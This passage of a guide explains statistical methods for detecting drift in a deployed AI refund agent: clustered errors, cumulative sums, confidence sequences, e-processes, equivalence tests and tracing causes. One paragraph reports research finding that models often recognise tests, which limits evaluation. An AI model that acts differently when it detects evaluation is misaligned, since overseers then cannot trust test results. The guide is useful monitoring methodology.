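Suppose the shop saves its graders time by drawing 80 customers and grading five runs from each. If the correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The 400 runs then carry only as much information as about 222 independent runs (400/1.8).

*A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, published by Statistics Canada, replaces *n* in the Wilson formula with this effective sample size. The later week's interval widens from 4.1–8.8% to 3.6–9.9%. If the baseline has the same design effect, *z* falls from 1.9 to 1.4 for the single week and from 3.1 to 2.3 for the four weeks. The four-week window still indicates drift, but its p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.02.

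The shop can avoid most of this loss by sampling cases instead of customers. Even if every customer had five cases among the week's 4,000, a random tenth of the cases would rarely include several from the same customer, so the design effect would be only about 1.08.

DROP, a reading test for language models, has many questions about each passage. Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large. The factor was 1.88 for a test that repeats the same maths questions in several languages, but only 1.10 for another reading test. Because the effect varies so much between tests, the shop has to estimate it from its own data.

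The cluster bootstrap is a general remedy that does not require a separate estimate of the correlation. For the refund agent, it works as follows:

1. From each period's sample, draw customers at random until there are as many as in the original, allowing the same customer to come up more than once.
2. Include all of a customer's graded runs each time that customer comes up.
3. Calculate the failure rate in each period and the difference between them.
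4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Kaplan used the same principle in the drift tests on small models, resampling whole questions instead of individual wordings. *evalci* (2026), an open Python library for comparing language models, calculates clustered standard errors, so an operator need not write that code.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap both understate the error when there are few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with at most 100 questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

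This matters if weeks behave like clusters, for instance when a promotion brings in many similar requests at once. The shop has only eight baseline weeks, too few to resample reliably, but their failure counts varied no more than expected by chance.

### Rare failures

McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, argue that an error margin should be judged relative to the rate being estimated. A margin of half a percentage point is useful when the failure rate is around 4%, but almost useless when it is around 0.2%.

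Large payments without approval are the shop's rarest and most serious failure. Software checked all 32,000 baseline cases and found none. If the records are complete, that count has no sampling error. But it does not show that the agent will never make such a payment, and the shop may still want to know how often it could happen in future.

The rule of three puts the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate at approximately 3/*n* when there are no failures in *n* independent cases. An agent with that failure rate would have about a 5% chance of showing no failures. Only the 3,200 or so large refunds count as cases, since small ones need no approval, so the limit is 3/3,200, or about one in 1,070. At 400 large refunds a week, that could still mean about 20 unapproved payments a year.

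When there are only a few failures, NIST's handbook recommends an exact interval based on the binomial distribution. Two unapproved payments in 400 large refunds would give an interval of about 0.1% to 1.8%. Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals wider than necessary, but that is a minor drawback when the failure is serious.

Comparing two periods needs only simple arithmetic when there are very few events. Suppose the baseline's 3,200 large refunds include no unapproved payments and the next four weeks' 1,600 include two. If the underlying rate had not changed, each unapproved payment would have had a one-in-three chance of falling in the later period. Both would fall there one time in nine, so two payments are weak evidence of drift. Three would all fall there one time in 27, or about 4%. The shop should act without waiting for a third, because its limit for unapproved payments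 is zero.

### Cost and other skewed measures

The Wilson formula applies only to rates. Cost and running time are reported as averages, which a few extreme runs can dominate. Suppose a normal refund run costs 5 cents, but one run in 200 gets stuck in a loop and costs $4. The true average is about 7 cents. A sample of 400 runs would contain two looping runs on average, but it could easily contain none or five, which would make its average cost about 5 or 10 cents even though the agent had not changed.

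The bootstrap does not solve this, because if the sample contains no loops, neither will any resample, and the interval will stay close to 5 cents. The shop does not need a sample, since telemetry records the cost of every run. With all 4,000 runs, the weekly average would usually stay between 6.2 and 7.9 cents.

The shop can also separate ordinary runs from extreme ones by reporting the median cost beside the share of runs that cost more than $1. The median would reveal a general price rise. The share is a proportion, so the Wilson formula and the comparison with the baseline both work for it.

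### Errors that larger samples do not reduce

A confidence interval that accounts only for sampling error can be too narrow, because another grader might have marked the same cases differently. Messing (2026) measured this problem for judge models in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In one test, three judges marked 141 answers to safety prompts under five wordings of the instructions and three temperature settings, repeating each combination eight times. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average result, and disagreement between judges about particular answers added 17%. The wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%.

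The usual standard errors leave out these sources of uncertainty. Messing found those standard errors to be 40–60% too small across the paper's tests, so a realistic interval would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

In Messing's simulations, confidence intervals became less reliable as the sample grew. Messing used 4,676 chatbot comparisons to simulate samples of different sizes, taking the average over all judges and wordings as the correct value. Intervals from one judge and one wording contained the correct value reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the larger sample narrowed the interval around that judge's own average. The problem was much smaller in a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge, where the usual intervals contained the correct value 91–93% of the time.

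Messing measured how much a result depends on the choice of judge. Part of that error cancels when the same judge grades both periods, so the refund shop should not simply double its intervals because of these figures. To check whether grading errors changed when the agent did, the shop can mix old and new cases and have a second person regrade them without seeing the dates.

There is no such cancellation for a claim about the level of failure, such as "at most 5%". If the shop uses judge models to support that claim, it should use several and calibrate their combined verdict against human grades. In Messing's safety test, averaging over three judges reduced the standard error by 38%.

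## Testing for drift repeatedly while limiting false alarms

The refund shop will compare the agent with its baseline every week while the agent is in service. A test at the 5% level wrongly flags an unchanged agent one time in 20, which may be acceptable for a single comparison. But over 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. If the shop tests ten measures every week, it can expect 26 false alarms a year (520 × 0.05). Staff who have investigated two dozen false alarms will probably ignore the next alarm, even if it is real.

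Because the weekly tests share one baseline sample, the 93% is slightly too high, but the expected number of false alarms is still 26.

More frequent checks make false alarms more likely. *Who Drifted* describes a common practice of repeating a rolling test at the 5% level after every new observation. In its experiments, this test raised a false alarm in 75% of drift-free data streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. In streams from the first dataset that did contain a change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

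The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the tests, which gives each of 52 weekly tests a threshold of about 0.1%. But this requires a fixed number of tests, and the shop has no planned last test. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes two ways to spread the 5% over an endless series by giving each test a smaller share than the one before. Under the better one, the test in week 52 would have a threshold of about one in 90,000. The paper shows that such corrections make real changes much harder to detect. Control charts, cumulative sums and confidence sequences handle repeated testing more efficiently.

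### Control charts

A control chart plots each week's failure rate between two limits that an unchanged process should rarely cross. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the usual limits for a rate *p* measured on *n* cases:

**p ± 3 × √[p(1 − p)/n]**

For the refund agent, the limits are 4.0% ± 2.9 points, so the upper limit is about 6.9%. The later week's 6.0% does not trigger an alarm. An alarm would require at least 28 failures in 400 cases, which would happen by chance about once in 290 weeks if the true rate were still 4.0%.

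The chart tests each week's sample separately, so it can miss a lasting rise in failures. If the agent's true failure rate rose to 6.0% and stayed there, only 23% of weekly samples would cross the limit. Many teams add rules, such as an alarm after a long run of points above the average. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on detecting small shifts, warns that these rules make false alarms much more frequent.

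### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from week to week. The shop chooses a reference value, which is the rise it will tolerate without adding to the sum, and a limit for the total:

**new sum = max(0, old sum + this week's rate − baseline rate − reference value)**

The textbook sets the reference value at half the shift that the operator wants to detect quickly, so a value of 1 point suits a rise of 2 points. If the failure rate stays at 6.0%, the sum reaches 1.0 in the first week, 2.0 in the second and 3.0 in the third, which exceeds the limit of 2.5 points and triggers the alarm. An ordinary week at 4.0% takes 1 point off the sum, so the effect of a single bad week soon disappears. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a long good period cannot hide a later decline.

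The average time between false alarms depends on both settings and is easiest to calculate in failures instead of percentage points. Each week, the shop adds the new failures to a running sum, subtracts 20, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 10. Before an alarm, the sum can take only 11 values, from 0 to 10. The binomial distribution gives the chance of moving from each value to every other one, and solving the resulting equations gives an average of about 600 weeks between false alarms. Software that assumes a normal distribution would overstate this interval, because counts of rare failures have a longer upper tail.

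The next table gives the average number of weeks until an alarm, counting only alarms for a rise.

| True failure rate (invented data) | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 290 | 600 |
| 4.5% | 66 | 57 |
| 5.0% | 21 | 13 |
| 6.0% | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 8.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The cumulative sum detects modest drift sooner than a control chart and raises fewer false alarms. The textbook suggests running both, since a control chart reacts faster to large shifts. For the refund agent, adding the chart would help very little, even if the failure rate doubled.

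Both methods treat the baseline rate as exact, although the shop's baseline sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3.4% to 4.7%. If the agent had failed 4.5% of the time all along, an alarm would go off about once a year without any drift (see the row for 4.5%).

When the cumulative sum raises an alarm, the shop can also use it to make a rough estimate of the new rate, by adding the baseline, the reference value, and the sum divided by the number of weeks since the sum was last zero. For the steady 6.0% rate, this gives 4.0 + 1.0 + 3.0/3 = 6.0%. With real data the estimate tends to be too high, because alarms are more likely when a sample happens to contain extra failures.

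After fixing a fault, staff can check the repair more quickly by restarting the sum at half its limit. A steady 6.0% would then trigger the alarm in the second week. In the textbook's example, this head start cut the average delay in detecting a moderate shift from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms fell only from 465 observations to 430.

An operator can't simply copy another agent's settings. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied models that decline during long conversations. For one of its two measures, the cumulative-sum thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini did not carry over to other models. In another experiment, the conversations meant to show normal behaviour got worse from the first turn. For one measure, no threshold kept false alarms to 5% in most configurations. The shop would face the same problem if the refund agent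 had been declining during its baseline weeks.

### Confidence sequences

A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, however long the series runs (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018, *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*). An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate in any single week, but a series of such intervals will eventually miss it. With a confidence sequence, the shop can check every day, or stop whenever it likes, without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

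One of their formulas is easy to adapt to a failure rate. After *t* graded cases with a failure rate of *p*, the interval is:

**p ± √[p(1 − p)] × √[(t + ρ) × ln((t + ρ)/(α²ρ))] / t**

Here *α* is 0.05 for 95% confidence, ln is the natural logarithm, and *ρ* sets the sample size at which the interval is narrowest relative to an ordinary one. At 95% confidence, *ρ* should be about an eighth of that sample size, so the shop might choose 630 for a quarter's 5,200 cases. The choice need not be exact, since the ratio of the interval's width to an ordinary one's rises by only about 20% at a hundred times the planned sample size.

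After 13 weeks at 4.0%, the formula gives ±0.8 points, while an ordinary interval gives ±0.5. After one week, the formula gives ±4.0 points and the ordinary interval gives ±1.9. The formula relies on a large-sample approximation developed in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021). Howard and colleagues also give a formula that is valid at every sample size, but its interval for the refund agent after four weeks would be ±3.1 points instead of ±1.6.

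To turn a confidence sequence into a drift test, Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for uncertainty in the baseline too. For the refund agent, the steps are:

1. Choose how large a rise to tolerate, and split the 5% risk of a false alarm equally between the baseline and the live data.
2. Calculate an upper limit for the baseline rate, which is 4.7%.
3. Each week, calculate the lower limit of the confidence sequence from all cases graded since the baseline.
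4. Raise an alarm if this lower limit exceeds 4.7% plus the tolerated rise.

An agent that has worsened by no more than the tolerated amount then has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering an alarm. With no tolerated rise, a steady rate of 6.0% triggers an alarm in week 9. If the shop tolerates a rise of 1 point, the alarm takes more than four years, because 6.0% is only about 0.3 points above the tolerated level. Testing directly against the 5% limit avoids the uncertainty about the baseline and takes 13 weeks to trigger an alarm.

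Podkopaev and Ramdas include a tolerated rise so that only harmful changes raise an alarm. In one experiment, they distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and tested whether each distortion raised a classifier's error rate by more than 10 points. Only shifting the digits was consistently harmful, although it looked like the mildest distortion to a person. The refund agent's requests might similarly change a lot without affecting its decisions, while a small change in wording could cause many errors.

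The main drawback for long-running agents is that the confidence sequence averages over the whole history. Suppose the refund agent works normally for 26 weeks and its failure rate then jumps to 6.0%. The test needs another 38 weeks to detect the rise, compared with nine if the rise had started immediately. *Monitors*, the guide to GLIDE's drift tests, suggests averaging only the most recent batches. Alternatively, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test every week and responding to the first alarm. This weakens the guarantee, because with a 5% risk for each test, the average time before a false alarm could be as short as 20 weeks.

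An operator with no baseline can use the method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), which also works backwards from the newest data. It can detect a change from one unknown rate to another, and it detects larger changes sooner.

### E-processes

An e-process measures the evidence for drift as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that the agent has got worse. The gambler starts with 1 unit. The shop chooses the old rate *p₀* and a worse rate *p₁* that it wants to detect, then updates the wealth after each graded case:

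- **after a failure, multiply by p₁/p₀**
- **after a correct decision, multiply by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀).**

With rates of 4% and 6%, a failure multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a correct decision multiplies it by 0.979. If the true rate is still 4%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler has no expected gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the shop can check as often as it likes and raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

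A week with 24 failures multiplies the wealth by about 6.1, so two such weeks in a row raise it to 38 and trigger the alarm. The alarm comes this quickly partly because the test treats the baseline as exact. If the shop sets *p₀* at the baseline's upper limit of 4.7% and splits the 5% risk as before, the wealth must reach 40, and the alarm doesn't come until week 6.

A long run of ordinary weeks delays the alarm here too. An ordinary week with 16 failures multiplies the wealth by 0.2, so after ten such weeks almost nothing is left. The gambler then needs 11 bad weeks, instead of two, to reach 20. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops methods that avoid this, including one that works like a cumulative sum. The shop resets the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With an alarm at 260, the average time between false alarms is at least 260 weeks, or five years, and a steady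 failure rate of 6.0% triggers the alarm in week 4.

After the reset, the shop can still guarantee a limit on how often false alarms occur on average, but no longer a 5% limit on the chance of ever having one. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that limiting the chance of ever having a false alarm, the stricter guarantee, often means slower detection.

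E-processes are most useful when nobody knows how the data normally vary. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that classic methods often need the data's distribution before the change to be known or simple, which is impractical for a language model's free-text inputs and outputs. The refund shop avoids this problem because a random sample of correct and failed decisions follows a known distribution.

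*Who Drifted* compared an e-process with Page–Hinkley, a relative of the cumulative sum that needed 60 extra drift-free streams for calibration. Both monitored the gap between a judge model's scores and fixed human grades. When a real model update made the judge slightly more lenient, the e-process detected the change in 97% of runs on the first dataset and 83% on the second, compared with 8% and 40% for Page–Hinkley. Both methods kept false alarms below the intended limit of 10%. The streams came from stored evaluation data with changes inserted at a known point, so the detection rates may not hold for live traffic.

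The shop can also combine human and judge grades in a sequential test. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does this with the same correction as prediction-powered inference. According to GLIDE, the weight given to the judge each week has to come from earlier weeks' data. If the shop tuned the weight on the week it was testing, it would lose the guarantee.

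### Which method to use

The table shows when each method would raise an alarm if monitoring had just begun and every weekly sample had exactly 24 failures.

| Method | False alarms | Main assumptions | Alarm at a steady 6.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart | About one in 290 weeks | Baseline rate is exact | Never |
| Cumulative sum | About one in 600 weeks | Baseline rate is exact; size of drift chosen in advance | Week 3 |
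| Confidence sequence | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | Samples are large | Week 9 |
| E-process, allowing for baseline uncertainty | At most about a 5% chance of ever having one | Size of drift chosen in advance | Week 6 |

The refund shop grades a fixed number of cases on a fixed schedule, so a cumulative sum is a good choice for its weekly alarm. A confidence sequence is better for an operator that grades irregularly or wants to publish a running failure rate with an interval.

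All four calculations assume that graded cases are independent. If one customer's cases tend to fail together, false alarms will be more frequent than the table shows. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that monitoring should often look for a change in behaviour conditional on the earlier interactions, because a model's interactions can depend on one another. Such dependence matters more for an agent with a long memory than for the refund agent, which starts each case afresh.

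### Testing many measures

A sequential method limits the risk of a false alarm from testing one measure repeatedly, but ten measures still create ten chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of measures. For an e-process, the shop would raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 200. The delay would grow by much less than tenfold, since the steady 6.0% would trigger the simplest version of the test in week 3 instead of week 2.

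If the shop divides the risk among ten measures and runs an ordinary weekly test on each at a threshold of 0.5%, it can still expect 2.6 false alarms a year. Ten cumulative sums that each average 600 weeks between false alarms would together produce about one every 60 weeks.

Combining everything into one measure reduces the number of tests but can hide drift in a small group. *Who Drifted* monitored simulated drift in one topic and one quality score. A test that pooled all topics never detected a mild version of this drift, but separate tests for each topic did. In the refund shop, if the failure rate for large refunds rose from 13% to 20%, the overall rate would rise by only 0.7 points, so large refunds should have their own test.

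The shop could give half the permitted false-alarm risk to the overall policy-breach rate and divide the rest among a few other important measures. It can still plot tool errors, costs and response times, but staff should treat unusual values as leads, not as evidence of drift. Large payments without approval need no statistical correction because none are allowed.

### Fixed cut-offs and the population stability index

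Some monitoring rules avoid significance tests by using the same cut-off for every sample. A well-known example is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check whether their loan customers still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. If *q* is a group's share of the baseline and *P* is its share now, then:

**PSI = sum over all groups of (P − q) × ln(P/q)**

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that these cut-offs ignore the sample size and the number of groups.

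Suppose the refund shop sorts requests into ten groups that were equally common in the baseline. By chance alone, the index would exceed the following values about 5% of the time:

| Requests in the later period | Value exceeded 5% of the time without any change |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | 0.004 |

If nothing had changed, the index would still exceed a cut-off of 0.1 about a third of the time with 100 requests. The same cut-off would miss changes many times larger than the noise with 4,000 requests.

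The rule works especially badly for rare failures. If the refund agent's failure rate doubled from 4% to 8%, the PSI for correct and failed decisions would be only 0.03, which counts as no substantial change. The failure rate would have to exceed 12% before the PSI reached 0.1.

To find a proper threshold, the shop can simulate many samples of the right size from the baseline shares, calculate the index for each, and take the value that 95% of the results fall below. But with large samples, a significance test can flag changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a group's share rose from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000, and the test rejected stability with a p-value of 0.15%, though few banks would care about such a small change. The shop therefore has to decide how much change matters before it looks at the data.

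### Equivalence tests and the three verdicts

Finding no significant change does not show that an agent is stable. A shop that grades only ten cases a week would usually find no significant change even if its agent's failure rate had doubled from 4% to 8%. To support a claim of stability, the shop needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any change larger than a stated margin.

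The refund shop could use a margin of 1 point, which is the distance from its 4% baseline to its 5% limit. It calculates a 95% interval for the change since the baseline and reaches one of three verdicts:

- **Drift shown:** the whole interval lies above or below zero.
- **Drift beyond the margin ruled out:** the whole interval lies between −1 and +1 point.
- **Undecided:** the interval meets neither condition.

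| Period (invented data) | Failure rate | 95% interval for the change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks, 96 failures in 1,600 cases | 6.0% | +0.7 to +3.4 points | Drift shown |
| Thirteen weeks, 208 failures in 5,200 cases | 4.0% | −0.9 to +0.8 points | Drift beyond 1 point ruled out |
| One week, 24 failures in 400 cases | 6.0% | −0.1 to +4.8 points | Undecided |
| One week, 16 failures in 400 cases | 4.0% | −1.7 to +2.5 points | Undecided |

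The failure rate in the last row exactly matches the baseline, but the result is still undecided because one week's sample can't rule out a rise of 2.5 points. Kaplan fixed equivalence bounds in advance and, when a test found no drift, stated how large a change the test could have missed. The shop should do the same and report "a rise of up to 2.5 points remains possible" instead of "no change".

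With very large samples, a test can detect drift that is smaller than the margin. An interval from +0.1 to +0.4 points would meet the conditions for the first two verdicts, and the shop should report both. If the shop claims only that the agent is no worse than before, it can ignore the lower end of the interval when ruling out drift beyond the margin.

Showing that the agent is stable takes a lot of data. Even if the agent had not changed, a thirteen-week sample would rule out a 1-point drift in both directions only about one time in four. Doubling the baseline sample to 6,400 cases would raise that to slightly more than half the time. If the shop needs to rule out only a rise, the chances are about six in ten with the present baseline and nearly eight in ten with the larger one. The result is also an average over the thirteen weeks, so it could hide a decline in the last two.

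Repeated equivalence tests can produce false reassurance. If the agent's true rate has risen by slightly more than the margin, each test has a small chance of wrongly concluding that the rise is within the margin. A team that tests every week and reports the first favourable result will eventually get one. It can prevent this by setting the test dates in advance, for example at the end of each quarter, or by using intervals that remain valid under repeated checks.

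### What to write down before testing begins

Almost every choice in this process can change the test result. The shop could wait for a good week before testing, raise the alarm limit after a near miss, or widen the margin until a bad quarter passes the test. A reviewer can rule these out only if the shop dated and signed its plan before the first comparison.

| Choice | Refund agent (invented) |
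|---|---|
| Main measure | Policy-breach rate, failure definition 1, baseline record 1 |
| Schedule | 400 random cases graded every week |
| Weekly alarm | Cumulative sum for rises, reference value 1 point, limit 2.5 points |
| Expected false alarms | One in about 600 weeks if the baseline rate is exactly 4.0% |
| Response to an alarm | Grade another 400 random cases from each of the last three weeks |
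| Confirmation | The new cases alone show a significant rise over the baseline at the 5% level |
| After a repair | Restart the cumulative sum at 1.25 points |
| Other formal tests | Large refunds, with a separate cumulative sum |
| Equivalence test | Margin of 1 point, at the end of each quarter |
| Missing grades | Finish the week's sample before calculating anything |

The extra sample matters because the weeks before an alarm tend to overstate the agent's failure rate. They triggered the alarm partly because they happened to contain many failures. Another 1,200 cases, drawn from the ungraded ones, do not share that bias. If the true failure rate has risen to 6.0%, this sample will confirm the drift about 80% of the time. If it doesn't, the verdict is undecided, and the shop should keep grading.

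The shop can change the plan later, for instance if the weekly sample grows to 800 cases. It should date the new version, give the reason, and apply it only to weeks that nobody has graded yet. The reviewer needs the full list of tests the shop ran, including those that raised no alarm, because one alarm in 500 tests is much weaker evidence than one alarm in five.

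## Tracing a confirmed change to its cause

Suppose the refund shop's cumulative sum raises an alarm, and people grade another 1,200 random cases from the last three weeks. They find 72 failures, or 6.0%, which confirms a rise over the 4.0% baseline. But a logging fault, stricter graders or harder cases could each produce the same figures, even if the agent works as before.

### The order of checks

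| Possible cause | What the refund shop does first |
|---|---|
| Recording fault | Compares missing runs, missing end markers and empty fields with the baseline weeks |
| Changed grading | Has people regrade old and new cases together, without dates |
| Changed mix of cases | Compares failure rates within each type of case |
| The shop's own releases | Reads the change log and runs the old and new versions side by side |
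| Changed tools or data | Repeats old lookups and compares the answers |
| Changed model behind the same name | Tests whether the vendor still serves the same model |

The shop should begin with the causes that don't involve a change to the agent, or its engineers could spend weeks repairing a working system. Its own releases come next because it has records of them and can reverse them. The vendor's model comes last because the shop knows least about it. The shop should complete all six checks even if an early one finds a cause, since several can overlap.

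A small recording fault can explain the entire rise. The 1,200 graded cases include about 120 large refunds. If a software update stopped copying employees' approvals into 24 of those traces, graders would see no approval for those refunds and mark them as failures. Without the fault, there would have been 48 failures, or 4.0%.

For the grading check, the shop can regrade 400 baseline cases in which graders originally found 16 failures. If graders now find 24 in the same cases, they have become stricter. A judge model needs the same check.

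### A changed mix of cases

The shop divides its requests into simple cases and disputed ones, in which what the customer says conflicts with the shop's records. For example, a customer may report that a parcel never arrived although the courier recorded a delivery.

| Type of case (invented data) | Share in baseline | Share in last three weeks | Failure rate in both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 75% | 50% | 2% |
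| Disputed | 25% | 50% | 10% |

As with a rise in large refunds before Christmas, the overall failure rate goes up although the agent is no worse at either type of case:

- **Baseline:** 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4.0%
- **Last three weeks:** 0.50 × 2% + 0.50 × 10% = 6.0%

To remove the effect of the mix, the shop applies the baseline shares to the new failure rates. The reweighted rate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4.0%, the same as the baseline. With 600 graded cases of each type, the 95% interval for the change is about ±1.2 points, so the agent could still have become slightly worse.

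A change in the mix of cases often explains only part of a rise in the failure rate. If disputed cases had grown to 40% of all cases and the agent now failed on 12% of them, the overall rate would again be 6.0%, but the reweighted rate would be 4.5%.

The report should contain both figures. The unadjusted 6.0% describes what happens to customers, and it exceeds the shop's 5% limit. The reweighted 4.0% is better evidence of whether the agent still works as it did at approval. Publishing only the reweighted rate could hide that the agent now handles many cases it is bad at, while engineers who saw only the unadjusted rate might look for a fault that does not exist. AWS similarly warns that teams choose the wrong remedy when they confuse a shift in inputs with a change in behaviour.

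Reweighting corrects only for the groups the shop has defined. Disputed cases may themselves have become harder, and a new type of case has no baseline failure rate. The shop should sort cases by facts recorded before the agent acts, such as the courier's delivery record. If it counted every case with an argument as disputed, an agent that confused customers would create more disputes, and reweighting would hide part of a real decline.

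### A fixed test set

A fixed test set is a collection of saved cases with agreed correct decisions. Suppose the refund shop runs the same 400 cases every Monday in a test copy of the system. The requests never change, so a change in the results must come from the agent, its tools, its model or ordinary variation between runs.

The shop can narrow the search further by running the set twice, once with a frozen copy of the order database and policy and once with the live tools. If failures rise only with the live tools, the tools or their data have probably changed. If failures rise in both runs, the shop should look at its prompt, its software and the model.

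A fixed test set becomes outdated as customers ask about new products and a new refund policy makes some of the agreed answers wrong. Engineers may also adjust the prompt until it passes these 400 cases, which raises the score more than it improves the agent. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for weighing the costs and risks of deployed language models, therefore recommends testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh set of cases from changed conditions. The shop could add 100 recent cases every quarter and report their results separately, so that scores on the original 400 remain comparable over time.

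Agents that recognise tests also limit the method. According to research Kaplan reviews, models can often recognise tests, and larger models are better at it. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. In Kaplan's own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, but Kaplan could not rule out that test recognition had an effect.

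The refund shop can give its saved cases realistic names and current dates, but it cannot prove that the agent treats them like real requests. If the Monday results stay good while the graded live cases get worse, the live cases are the better evidence.

### Disagreement between versions

An overall failure rate can stay the same while many individual decisions change. Abbas and colleagues measure this with the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

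**D(t, t+1) = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]**

Here *x* is a request drawn from the system's traffic, and *gₜ(x)* is the type of outcome version *t* chooses, such as answering, declining, escalating to a person or authorising an action. For the refund agent, the outcomes could be paying, refusing and asking for approval. In practice, an operator estimates *D* on its fixed test set.

| 400 saved cases (invented) | Old version right | Old version wrong |
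|---|---|---|
| New version right | 366 | 10 |
| New version wrong | 18 | 6 |

If the two versions chose different outcomes only in the 28 cases where one was right and the other wrong, *D* is 28/400, or 7%. The failure rate rose from 4.0% to 6.0%, but chance alone would split 28 changed cases at least this unevenly nearly one time in five. If 14 cases had changed in each direction, the failure rate would have stayed at 4.0% and *D* would still be 7%.

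Abbas and colleagues point out that a high *D* is not itself a failure, because an update may correct old mistakes. *D* identifies the cases that somebody should inspect, but it misses changes within an outcome type. If the new version pays $140 where the old one paid $240, both outcomes count as "pay", so the shop still has to grade the decisions.

The shop also needs to know how often a single version changes its decision when rerun on the same case. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, used a similar measure, the share of prompts on which two versions gave different final answers. According to Kaplan, in the 2024 edition of their study, a single version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. If the old refund agent changes its decision on 5% of cases when the shop reruns it, a *D* of 7% is weak evidence that the new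 version differs.

### The operator's own releases

In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problem to the company's product changes and states that its API (the interface through which other software calls the model) was unaffected.

| Change | Period | What users noticed |
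|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | The agent seemed less intelligent |
| A fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | The agent forgot things and repeated itself |
| A prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Code quality fell |

Each change affected different users at different times, so the result looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, neither staff use nor the company's existing tests reproduced the problems, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to discover that reasoning was being deleted. Engineers traced the prompt problem by removing lines to see what each one did. They ran a broader set of tests than they had used before the release, and one showed a 3% drop.

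A change log gives the search a starting point. For each change, it should record the time, the old and new values, the person responsible and the share of traffic affected. The refund shop should log new graders, tool updates, vendor notices and sales promotions as well as its own software releases. Deployment software can write many of these entries automatically, before anyone knows what happened to the failure rate.

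Timing alone is weak evidence of cause. If the shop makes two changes a week and the alarm comes three weeks after the drift began, about six changes fall within that period, and one of them will usually look plausible. A promotion that started in the same week could also have brought in harder cases.

A staged release gives much stronger evidence if the shop assigns customers to the new or old version at random. It should assign whole customers rather than individual cases, so that nobody switches between versions. If, for example, 10% of customers get the new version and the rest keep the old one, both groups face the same promotions, tools and vendor faults, so a difference larger than chance would explain is evidence that the new version caused it. If the shop grades 200 cases from each group every week for four weeks, it can reliably detect a difference of about 2.7 points.

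The shop still has to measure failures in both groups. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company already released changes to small groups first in 2025, but its evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported that summer. After the 2026 faults, Anthropic promised to test every prompt change more broadly, and to add waiting periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the agent less capable.

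In a side-by-side run, both versions handle the same requests, so differences between cases don't affect the comparison. The new version runs in a test copy that cannot make payments, and no real customer has to receive its decisions. The run can also separate the effects of two changes that went live together. The next table shows invented failure rates for 2,000 saved cases.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
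|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| New model | 4.3% | 6.0% |

Neither change does much harm alone, but together they do. If the shop had compared only the 4.0% and 6.0% figures, it could have blamed either the prompt or the model. Similarly, Anthropic's instruction to write less caused harm in combination with other prompt changes.

Reversing a change is the quickest remedy, but a single reversal gives only another before-and-after comparison. The measured failure rate often falls after an alarm anyway, because the rate measured in the weeks before it tends to be higher than the true rate. To check whether the change was the cause, the shop can keep a random group of saved or live cases on the suspect version for a while, if that version's errors are harmless enough.

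### Changed tools and data

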